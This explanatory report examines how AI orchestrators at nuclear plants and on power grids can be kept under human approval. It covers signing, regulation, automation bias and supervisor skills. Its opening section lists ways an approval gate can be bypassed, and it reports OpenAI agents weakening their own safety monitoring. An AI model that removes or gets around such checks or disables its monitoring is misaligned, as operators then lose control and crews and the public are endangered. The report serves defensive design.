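A good log shows that someone removed the approval step but does not prevent it. An administrator can switch off an ordinary setting in seconds, which is why Flores Montano wants the approval step built into a signed program. The builder signs the finished program with a secret key, and the plant's computers refuse to run anything without a valid signature. To remove the approval step, someone has to change the source code, rebuild the program, get it signed and install it.

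Signing the program is a real improvement, but people can get round it without touching the code. Each site draws up its own list of consequential actions, which may well be kept in an ordinary file. If someone raised the threshold for approving a change in output from 5 megawatts to 5,000, no change to a single generator would ever need approval, because no generator is that large. The program and its signature would be unchanged. Someone could also install an older signed version with weaker rules, or give the orchestrator a password for the breaker interface so that it can bypass the gate. The signature therefore has to cover the list and its thresholds, the computers have to reject old versions, and the breakers have to accept commands only from the gate.

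A signature also shows only who signed a program, not what the program does. In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders inserted hidden code into network-management software while its maker, SolarWinds, was building it. The company signed the result as usual, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. One defence is for two independent teams to build the program from the same source and compare fingerprints. This catches code inserted during one of the builds, but not a bad change to the shared source.

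Who controls the software build matters most. If the supplier holds the source code and the signing key, the plant's managers cannot remove the human approval step during a busy shift, but the supplier can remove it from every customer's plant with one update. If the plant holds them, its own engineers can remove it, perhaps under pressure from those managers.

The need to rebuild a program from source once made it harder to remove an approval check, partly because rebuilding took skilled work. AI now writes much new software, and a coding agent with access to the source could probably find the check, delete it and rebuild the program within minutes. This could happen without anyone intending harm. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their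 own monitoring* (2026).

The remaining protection is control over who may sign a new version. An owner can keep the signing key in a separate device that works only when two people from different departments agree, and can deny the orchestrator and any coding agent access to it. Before those two people sign, independent testers should try to make the new version act without approval.

The difference between a setting and built-in code is therefore smaller than Flores Montano suggests. A setting that takes two people to change, and that triggers a control-room alarm when they change it, protects the approval requirement better than a program that one engineer can rebuild and sign alone. In both designs, a fault in the approval screen should take the orchestrator out of service and never let it continue without approval.

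### Quality assurance and change control at reactors

Appendix B to Part 50, which long predates signed software, sets quality-assurance requirements for safety-related equipment at nuclear plants. It requires someone other than the original designer to check a design, and later changes need control comparable to that of the original. Retraining a model that is part of safety-related equipment is therefore a design change. But many orchestrators would fall outside Appendix B because they belong in the plant's control systems, not its protection system.

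The NRC reports complaints that Appendix B, which dates from 1970, does not explicitly address digital systems or software. Applicants have to rely on guidance, which they may interpret differently. The agency has proposed a voluntary alternative, Appendix T, with specific criteria for software. Only applicants copying a plant that somebody has already built and operated could use it, and their changes to the design could not affect how its listed equipment operates. An applicant that added an orchestrator might therefore not qualify. The NRC might also stop overseeing suppliers to plants that use Appendix T, which would be a loss if a supplier held the key to the plant's software.

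Section 50.59 of the regulations covers changes to a plant or procedures described in the plant's safety analysis report. The owner may make such a change without the NRC's approval unless it alters the technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. One is a more than minimal increase in the likelihood that important safety equipment will malfunction. Another is the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any evaluated in the report, which a retrained model might well create. The owner must record why a change needs no approval and, for changes to the plant itself, keep the record until the licence ends.

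Section 50.59 might not apply to a model update that affected nothing described in the plant's safety analysis report. But the rule covers changes to how a plant controls a function, as well as changes to equipment. If the report states that a supervisor approves every command from the orchestrator to a feedwater pump, the owner has to evaluate any plan to drop that approval. The owner could also ask the NRC to put the requirement in the technical specifications, which the owner cannot change without the agency's agreement. Running the plant without the supervisor's approval would then breach its licence, even if the software were easy to rebuild. For a reactor, this is probably a stronger barrier than any safeguard in the code.

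The NRC wants to make section 50.59 more flexible. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) summarises two proposed changes. Under the first, owners could use risk calculations to show that a change does not increase the likelihood of an accident or malfunction more than minimally. The NRC explains that owners would estimate how much the change raises the frequency of core damage and of large, early releases of radioactivity. They would also have to maintain safety margins and defence in depth, and their risk model would have to cover the change fully. Modelling an orchestrator fully would be difficult, since CNSC, ONR and NRC know of no method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail.

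The second proposed change would let owners change the calculation methods in a plant's safety analysis themselves. They would have to follow an NRC-approved programme for checking a model against its specification and against reality, and for estimating its uncertainty. At present, an owner generally needs the NRC's approval to switch to a new method, unless the agency has already approved it for that purpose. The NRC describes the change as a shift from evaluating each model to evaluating the process that shows a model is credible.

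The proposal would apply to an AI model that predicts fuel temperatures, not to an orchestrator's commands. The same approach could plausibly work for orchestrators whose models change every few months, and CNSC, ONR and NRC likewise mention keeping AI systems consistent with a change-control process that people set in advance. The approach's weakness is that safety would depend on the approved tests. Engineers can compare predicted temperatures with measured ones, but would find it much harder to list everything a language model might get wrong after retraining.

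The rules may change further. In September 2026, the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of licensing and oversight for both existing and new plants (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

### Cybersecurity rules and the grid's baselines

Nuclear cybersecurity rules protect digital systems associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness. Before modifying such a system, owners must evaluate how the change would affect its resistance to attack. A retrained model that gives worse advice could therefore pass if it gives intruders no new way in. A manager who uses valid authority to switch off the approval requirement is not an attacker either.

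The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes to cut about 19% of the controls in the agency's main cybersecurity guidance, partly to put safety and security ahead of general good practice. Applicants for new plants could also choose a rule that scales protection to the consequences of an attack. An owner who relies on an orchestrator's log should keep the controls that protect logs and software updates, even if the agency drops them.

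The proposal would also abolish a special procedure for notifying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of cyber events. No plant has ever used it, but the commission notes that plants have reported incidents through its ordinary safety and security channels instead.

On the American grid, NERC's standard CIP-010-4 requires utilities to keep a baseline record of the software and security patches on their more important control systems, and to authorise and document any change to it. Before installing new software, they must verify its source and integrity if the supplier provides a way to do so. For the most critical systems, they must also check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

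Under these rules, a utility would detect that someone had replaced the orchestrator's program. It might not detect a new model, because the baseline lists software by name and version, and a supplier could retrain a model without changing either. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, it can change without altering any file at the utility. The baseline should therefore include fingerprints of the model, its standing instructions, and its lists of tools and consequential actions. The utility's contract should forbid the supplier from changing a remote model without notice.

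A companion standard, CIP-007-6, requires utilities to log security events such as logins and malicious code, and to keep the logs of their most critical systems for at least 90 days. It does not require a record of why a supervisor approved a switching plan. A utility that kept only these logs might not be able to show who made a decision four months earlier.

The four sets of rules would treat a new or retrained model differently:

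| Rules | Probable status of the update | How it could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix B | Design change | The orchestrator is not safety-related |
| Section 50.59 | Change that may need a written evaluation | It affects nothing in the safety analysis report |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | Modification to evaluate beforehand | It makes the advice worse but attacks no easier |
| CIP-010-4 | Change to the baseline | The version number stays the same, or the model runs elsewhere |

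All four depend on somebody changing something, but CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that a model can also get worse as its surroundings change. For example, a model trained to recognise normal vibration in a new pump may misjudge the same pump after ten years of wear. Retraining might fix this but could introduce new errors. Owners therefore need to retest an orchestrator on a schedule, even when its software has not changed.

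### Whether records deter overrides

Detailed records can discourage supervisors from overriding the orchestrator if they expect managers to use the records against them. The log shows who overrode a good proposal and when, and that supervisor can't point to the orchestrator's recommendation as an excuse, as they could after following a bad one.

A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Let p be the probability that a proposal is wrong, B₁ the blame for a needless override, and B₂ the blame for accepting a bad proposal. A supervisor who cares only about avoiding blame will override if:

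p > B₁ / (B₁ + B₂)

If managers blame a supervisor equally for accepting a wrong proposal and overriding a right one, the supervisor overrides when the proposal is more likely wrong than right. If they blame a needless override four times as heavily, the supervisor overrides only when more than 80% sure that the proposal is wrong. Safety might require an override at a 10% chance of error, for instance if refusing the proposal would delay work by an hour and accepting it could injure a crew. Real supervisors also care about safety, so blame affects them less than it does in this model, but the model shows that managers can weaken human authority without changing any software.

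Flores Montano's ban on using logged overrides against operators has to be in employment rules and union agreements, because software cannot enforce it. A manager who reads the log can remember an override months later when deciding on a promotion. The log's custodian also has to control access and record who reads it.

American aviation has used a similar separation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential safety reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, rather than to their regulator. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. The scheme has received more than a million reports, which suggests that people will record their own mistakes if they trust whoever keeps the records. The comparison is limited, however, because those reports are voluntary, whereas an override log is automatic.

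A rule that protects supervisors' honest judgements, including wrong ones, would be more workable than complete immunity. A supervisor might override the orchestrator recklessly or even maliciously, and an owner cannot promise that the NRC will take no action against a licensed operator. Under this rule, only an independent panel could decide that an override was reckless. Reviewers should also examine a random sample of approvals as closely as overrides, so that disagreeing with the orchestrator does not in itself attract scrutiny.

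Overrides are also some of the best evidence of an orchestrator's faults. If three shifts reject the same kind of proposal, the orchestrator is probably getting something wrong. To find the fault, engineers need the reasons for the overrides and the plant conditions, but usually not the operators' names. The custodian can withhold the names until an investigator has a reason to ask for them.

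## Whether the supervisor can still judge

An audit record can show that a supervisor approved a proposal, but not that the supervisor would have recognised a bad one. Recognising a bad proposal takes knowledge and practice, which people lose when a machine does most of the work. Psychologists have studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms for more than forty years. Much of their evidence comes from students doing simplified tasks, so it is less clear what would happen to a licensed crew supervising an AI orchestrator.

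### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a plant can make its operators' work harder. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators the ones they can't. Operators then spend most of their time watching the automatic system and take over only when it fails. By then something is usually wrong with the plant, so they need more than their normal skill, but they have had little chance to practise for a long time.

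An experienced operator raises a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After months of watching a machine do the job, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. If the readings then swing up and down, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was clumsy.

Operators also forget how the plant behaves when they stop controlling it themselves, because people learn this by acting on the plant and seeing the result. They may not know its present state either. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from a machine within a minute doesn't have time to do this.

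After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault. If a tank springs a small leak, the controller opens the supply valve a little further, and the level stays normal until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. Language models often do the opposite, producing wrong answers that read as well as right ones.

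Companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, then expect a person to confirm that it decides correctly. Bainbridge called this part of the monitor's task impossible. If an orchestrator compares 400 ways of rerouting power and proposes one, the supervisor can check that the proposed route overloads no line, but not that the other 399 were worse. Bainbridge argued that if a person must check the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if this is less efficient.

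*Ironies of Automation* is a short review of other people's research, and it predates AI that can describe its plans in sentences. But Bye raises much the same questions about AI in nuclear plants, including whether a generation that has only ever monitored and reviewed will be able to intervene. Bainbridge noted that early automated plants may have depended on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would not have.

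### Complacency, automation bias and lost awareness

Complacency means monitoring a machine less closely because it has been reliable. A supervisor who has approved 2,000 sound switching plans might stop comparing each new one with the grid diagram.

Automation bias can cause errors of omission and errors of commission, the standard terms used in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026). In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, as happened in Ohio in 2003 after the alarm software stopped. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice despite evidence against it, for example by approving a plan to earth a line while a meter shows that the line is live.

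Situation awareness means knowing what the plant is doing, understanding why, and anticipating what it will do next. A supervisor can lose it without making any mistake at first. If an orchestrator has rerouted power four times during a shift, a supervisor who approved each change separately may not discover until the orchestrator stops working that they no longer know how the whole grid is connected.

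A more accurate machine can make these problems worse. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation in Washington, points out that a review aid that is 95% accurate may do the most damage after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

### What a careless reviewer lets through

Suppose an orchestrator makes n proposals a day, a share p of them are wrong, and the supervisor catches a share c of the wrong ones. The average time between errors that get through, in days, is:

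1 / (n × p × (1 − c))

With 100 proposals a day, the results are:

| Share of proposals that are wrong | Share of those the supervisor catches | One error gets through about every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 100 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 14 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 143 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | None | 100 days |

If the supervisor's catch rate falls from 90% to 30%, seven times as many errors get through. Suppose a plant has one uncaught error every 100 days at the 90% catch rate, and the supplier then makes the orchestrator ten times more reliable. If the supervisor responds to the better record by catching only 30% of errors, the plant will have one uncaught error every 143 days, which is far short of a tenfold improvement. If the supervisor stops catching errors altogether, the plant will be back to one every 100 days.

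The numbers are invented, and a real catch rate would vary with the kind of error and the time of night. An owner can't calculate the catch rate from the audit record. The bad proposals a supervisor refused are easy to find there, but the ones the supervisor approved look like ordinary approvals until something goes wrong. The owner has to measure the rate in tests where somebody knows which proposals are wrong.

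### Experiments on how much to automate

Laboratory experiments give Bainbridge's argument some support. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them co-wrote, covering 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, such as a system that only analysed readings and one that also recommended what to do. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the system worked, but performed worse when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

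The rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance is +1 if performance always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls. Across the experiments, it averaged +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for manual performance after a breakdown, and −0.29 for situation awareness. The results varied a good deal. Of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, four showed no effect and two showed that automation improved it.

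The trade-off was much stronger in six experiments comparing systems that analysed information with systems that also chose an action. The correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, though few of the six tested a breakdown. People who choose actions themselves seem to stay more aware of what is happening.

An orchestrator that proposes one switching sequence and waits for approval leaves authority with the supervisor, but it has already made the choice. This complicates supervisory primacy, because approving a sequence doesn't maintain the supervisor's understanding of the situation the way working out the sequence would.

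Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. They had no licence, no crew and perhaps an hour of practice, so these effects may be larger or smaller in a control room.

### Licensed crews in simulators

The most direct challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from a study of nuclear operators, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear plant, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation from a computerised procedure system. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

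Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment didn't test the failure that matters, which is a failure of the procedure system itself. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the procedure system kept working, and a working aid can be expected to help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also object that the measure of situation awareness captured whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the values. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real difference in performance. The crews' own ratings suggested that they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

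The criticism about the valve seems decisive for an orchestrator, because the main worry is that a system that appears to be working will make a bad proposal. But Wickens and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex work. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that more experiments on simple tasks could not settle the question, because simple and complex systems differ in kind.

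Other control-room studies have found mixed effects. Tao (2021) found that operators using highly automated emergency procedures performed well with a lower mental workload, but their situation awareness fell.

Halden researchers have also tested what happens when a procedure system is wrong. The system normally marked a step with a green tick if the plant met the required condition and a red cross if it did not, but the researchers made it show some false ticks and crosses. Unlicensed operators at a training centre noticed the false crosses but missed the false ticks, probably because a cross stops the work and prompts someone to look, while a tick lets the work continue. In a follow-up at a nuclear plant's training simulator, however, the crew checked everything, as its written rules and training required.

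This is the most encouraging evidence that supervisors can catch bad proposals, since it suggests that a crew's working habits can overcome automation bias. But the study was small, checking everything takes time, and comparing one tick with one gauge is much easier than judging a twenty-step plan.

Researchers often use novices because systematic experiments with real operators and full scenarios are difficult to run, according to the NRC. The NRC ran three large experiments in which novices carried out common control-room tasks, then a fourth with formerly licensed operators. It says the fourth further validated the earlier findings. Novices may therefore be acceptable stand-ins for operators in some basic tasks, but that doesn't make them good stand-ins for a supervisor who must know enough about the plant to reject a plausible plan.

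### Clinicians, pilots and people who supervise AI agents

Medicine has produced the most controlled research on expert users. Stein summarises a randomised study in which clinicians in 13 American states diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. In another study, trainee doctors' accuracy in reading heart traces fell from 57% to 48% when researchers deliberately made a computer's interpretations wrong.

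In simulator research that Stein describes, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, although they had said they would not. People's confidence that they would resist bad advice is therefore weak evidence that they will.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents gradually weakens the abilities needed to supervise them well. One problem is approval fatigue, in which an agent requests permission so often that its user stops reading the requests. They also cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which experienced programmers supervising coding agents tended to trust that an agent would follow its plan, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. A grid supervisor could make the same mistake by approving any plan that passed the automatic limit checks, even though a plan can stay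 within every limit and still disconnect the wrong customer.

Mitchell and colleagues also fear a feedback loop, because developers commonly train models on people's responses. If a supplier used a tired supervisor's approvals as examples of good proposals, the next version of the orchestrator might make more proposals like the ones the supervisor should have refused.

They wrote a position paper and ran no experiment. Much of the research they cite covers office tasks or short periods, so it can't show what ten years of supervising an orchestrator would do to a control-room crew. Park and colleagues' sessions with programmers and Faas and colleagues' drone experiment have the same limitation.

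The studies carry over to control rooms to different degrees:

| Evidence | Who took part | How far it applies to an orchestrator's supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| The 2014 meta-analysis | Mostly students | The direction is plausible, but the size is uncertain |
| Jamieson and Skraaning | Licensed nuclear crews | The setting is right, but the automation never failed |
| False ticks and crosses | Unlicensed operators, then a plant crew | The type of error is right, but the checks were simple |
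| Medical studies in Stein | Doctors and trainees | They were experts, but usually judged single cases without a crew |
| Studies in Mitchell and colleagues | Mostly programmers and office users | The AI is similar, but mistakes are easier to undo |

### Designing a job that people can do

Nuclear engineers try to prevent these problems by designing the human role along with the equipment. They start with function allocation, which means deciding what people and machines will each do. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), written by NRC staff, traces the practice to a list that Paul Fitts published in 1951. Fitts thought people were better at improvising and exercising judgement, and machines at repetitive work and calculation. AI has blurred that division, so designers now have to consider the particular task and its circumstances.

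NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for reviewing human factors engineering, treats function allocation as one step in a longer process. Suppose an applicant wants an orchestrator to propose isolating one of a plant's two cooling lines when it detects a leak. Reviewers would first examine why the applicant gave the proposal to software and the decision to an operator. The task analysis should then establish what the operator needs to know to reject a bad proposal, including whether the other line's pump is available. The operator's screen should display the pump's status, and the procedures and training should cover the decision. A companion guide, NUREG-0700, has detailed criteria for displays, alarms and controls.

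Applicants then validate the finished design by having crews use it in a realistic simulator. The participants should represent the people who will run the plant, such as licensed operators rather than the system's designers. The scenarios include failures of instruments and displays. For an orchestrator, applicants should add cases in which the software appears to work normally but proposes isolating the wrong line.

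The process suits orchestrators well, but the guidance is old. The current edition of NUREG-0711 dates from 2012, and its main technical basis for function allocation dates from 1983. Dickerson and colleagues report that the NRC has found gaps in both guides for adaptive automation, in which the machine takes on more or less work as conditions change. The guides help reviewers assess how operators monitor such a system and detect its failures, but they provide too little guidance on what should trigger a change and how the operator's role changes with it. Allowing an orchestrator to act with fewer approvals as it proves reliable would raise both questions.

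There is also little discussion of how to present an AI system's conclusions to operators, even though AI models now diagnose plant conditions well, according to *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026).

Bye warns that designers driven by technology have often considered people last. If a plant will rely on human oversight, its designers have to include that role from the start. By the time a crew fails a validation test, the owner may find it cheaper to rewrite the procedures than to redesign the software.

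### Handing over in both directions

When an orchestrator stops, the supervisor needs to know which actions it has finished, which are under way and what must happen next. Training should include sudden failures as well as planned handovers. If a plant can't wait for someone to work this out, Bainbridge suggested that operators could gain time with a few responses practised until they need little thought. Such responses work only for failures that engineers understand well enough to prepare for.

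American operators already practise some of this. The NRC's standard list of exercises for keeping a licence current includes changing power with manual rod control and handling a faulty automatic controller that affects reactivity.

The return to automatic operation gets less attention. Before the orchestrator resumes, it needs a record of what the supervisor changed by hand and why, or its next plan may undo the changes. The supervisor has to know which tasks the orchestrator is taking back. Bainbridge compared uncertainty about this to a human team without a clear division of responsibilities. A crew can practise both handovers in one exercise by taking over from the orchestrator and then bringing it back.

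### The RegLab exercise

The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, recently brought regulators, plant operators and technology developers together to discuss how nuclear plants might adopt AI. The agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* summarises the first round, which considered an AI system that would look for anomalies in a plant's data in real time. Regulators or technical organisations in seven countries, including the United States, Britain and France, supported the project.

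The participants examined a hypothetical safety case over two workshops. They saw possible benefits in earlier fault detection, wider safety margins and lower costs. They also concluded that being able to explain an AI system's output is essential but not sufficient where the stakes for safety are high. A plant would still need defence in depth and good evidence that the data the AI used was sound and representative.

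According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), participants also worried that AI would degrade people's skills. They suggested having rule-based software or a physics model corroborate the AI's output, or using the AI only as a second analysis alongside conventional methods. The report recommended more training for both sides, so that developers understand nuclear operations and plant staff understand the AI.

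RegLab did not test software or take measurements of operators, so its findings are expert judgement. They matter mainly because regulators and developers reached them together. A supplier who offers explanations as the main safeguard for a high-stakes system can expect resistance from the regulators.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is some of the weakest. In the medical study with biased AI, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed tests of a leading framework for showing people what an automated agent is doing and why. Performance and trust improved in some experiments but not in others, and situation awareness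 improved little or not at all.

In nuclear operations, transparent displays appear to help crews more with simple equipment than with automated agents. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews. In two of them, displays made the workings of controllers, interlocks and similar equipment visible, and the crews appeared to benefit. The third used a display for an automated agent that carried out procedures, and the benefit did not appear. An orchestrator is much more like that agent than like a controller or an interlock.

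Independent indications have a stronger engineering case than the orchestrator's explanations, because an explanation may repeat the mistake in the proposal, while a separate meter can reveal it. Someone still has to look at the meter and believe it, and Ohio's grid operators did not believe their neighbours' early warnings in 2003. A plant should therefore show the independent reading next to the proposal and automatically block approval when the two plainly conflict.

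Another approach is to make supervisors record their own judgement before they see the orchestrator's. Mitchell and colleagues report that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer first. The meta-analysis also supports keeping people involved in choosing actions. But recording a judgement first gives only partial protection. In the medical studies that Stein reviews, clinicians who had answered correctly switched to a wrong answer in 6% to 11% of cases after seeing automated advice. Recording a judgement also takes time. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer help made performance worse because operators made the decision anyway and then had to check the computer. Owners should probably save this method for rare and irreversible actions, such as energising a line after repairs.

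Operators need regular practice without AI because unused skills fade. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator if that was impractical. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so crews also need practice in solving unfamiliar problems. Some operators may welcome the chance to run the plant by hand. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching it to manual.

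The evidence that practice helps is strong for manual control, where nuclear plants and airlines have long relied on simulators. The case that it helps people review an AI system's plans rests more on analogy. An owner could test this by having some crews plan one outage a week themselves while others only review the orchestrator's plans, then comparing the share of errors each group catches.

Good evidence supports planting errors during training. Stein reports that pilots who experience deliberate automation failures become less prone to automation bias than those who are only told that failures are possible, though the bias does not disappear. Poor training can make the bias worse. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft that their system had classified as threats, killing three people. A later analysis attributed the shootdowns partly to training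 that had not stressed independent verification.

Planting errors in live work is more doubtful. Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", giving operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them alert. Bainbridge had warned against artificially making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Airports do something similar when software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards. But a screener who misses the image can carry on with the next bag. A supervisor who approves a false proposal to open a breaker may believe that the breaker is now open even if the software never sends the command, a danger that simulators avoid.

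Planted errors can also provide the missing catch rate, if the test is large enough. A crew that finds 18 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 90%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. This result is enough to rule out a rate of 30%, but not to show that the crew is as good as the owner hopes.

A second reviewer helps less than one might expect. According to Stein, teams in experiments were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had failed to flag, perhaps because each person assumed someone else had checked. People who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both omission and commission, but having to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. If a plant requires two approvals, the reviewers should work separately and check different things.

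### Whether the team can beat either alone

A supervisor and an orchestrator might together do better than either alone. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight. Handover requires only that a person take over when the AI fails, and error detection requires the person to notice bad outputs. Synergy requires the person to reject bad outputs without overriding good ones.

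AI can improve people's work. Stein cites a trial in which help from GPT-4, a language model, raised the accuracy of decisions about patients with chest pain from 47% to 65% in one group of patients and from 63% to 80% in another. The trial does not show that people using GPT-4 did better than GPT-4 would have done alone.

The results are less favorable when researchers compare people working with AI against both the people alone and the AI alone. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations tended to gain where the people were better than the AI to begin with, presumably because they could tell when to overrule it.

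Adding a human supervisor can make things worse because supervisors also make mistakes. Suppose a supervisor catches 90% of wrong proposals but also refuses 1% of sound ones. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, the supervisor refuses about 11 sound proposals for every wrong one stopped. That is a good trade-off where a wrong approval could injure someone, but it may be a bad one for small voltage adjustments.

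Control rooms favour the team in one respect, because supervisors often know things the orchestrator does not. A colleague may have phoned to say the repair crew is running late, or an operator may have heard an odd noise from a pump that still gives normal readings. A supervisor with this information adds something even when the orchestrator is better at every calculation, though a supervisor who sees only the orchestrator's own screen has much less to add.

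The simulator experiments with licensed crews compared degrees of automation, but did not compare a crew with an AI system working alone. An owner who claims that a crew and an orchestrator perform better together than either does alone should test all three arrangements in the same scenarios, including some in which the orchestrator is wrong.
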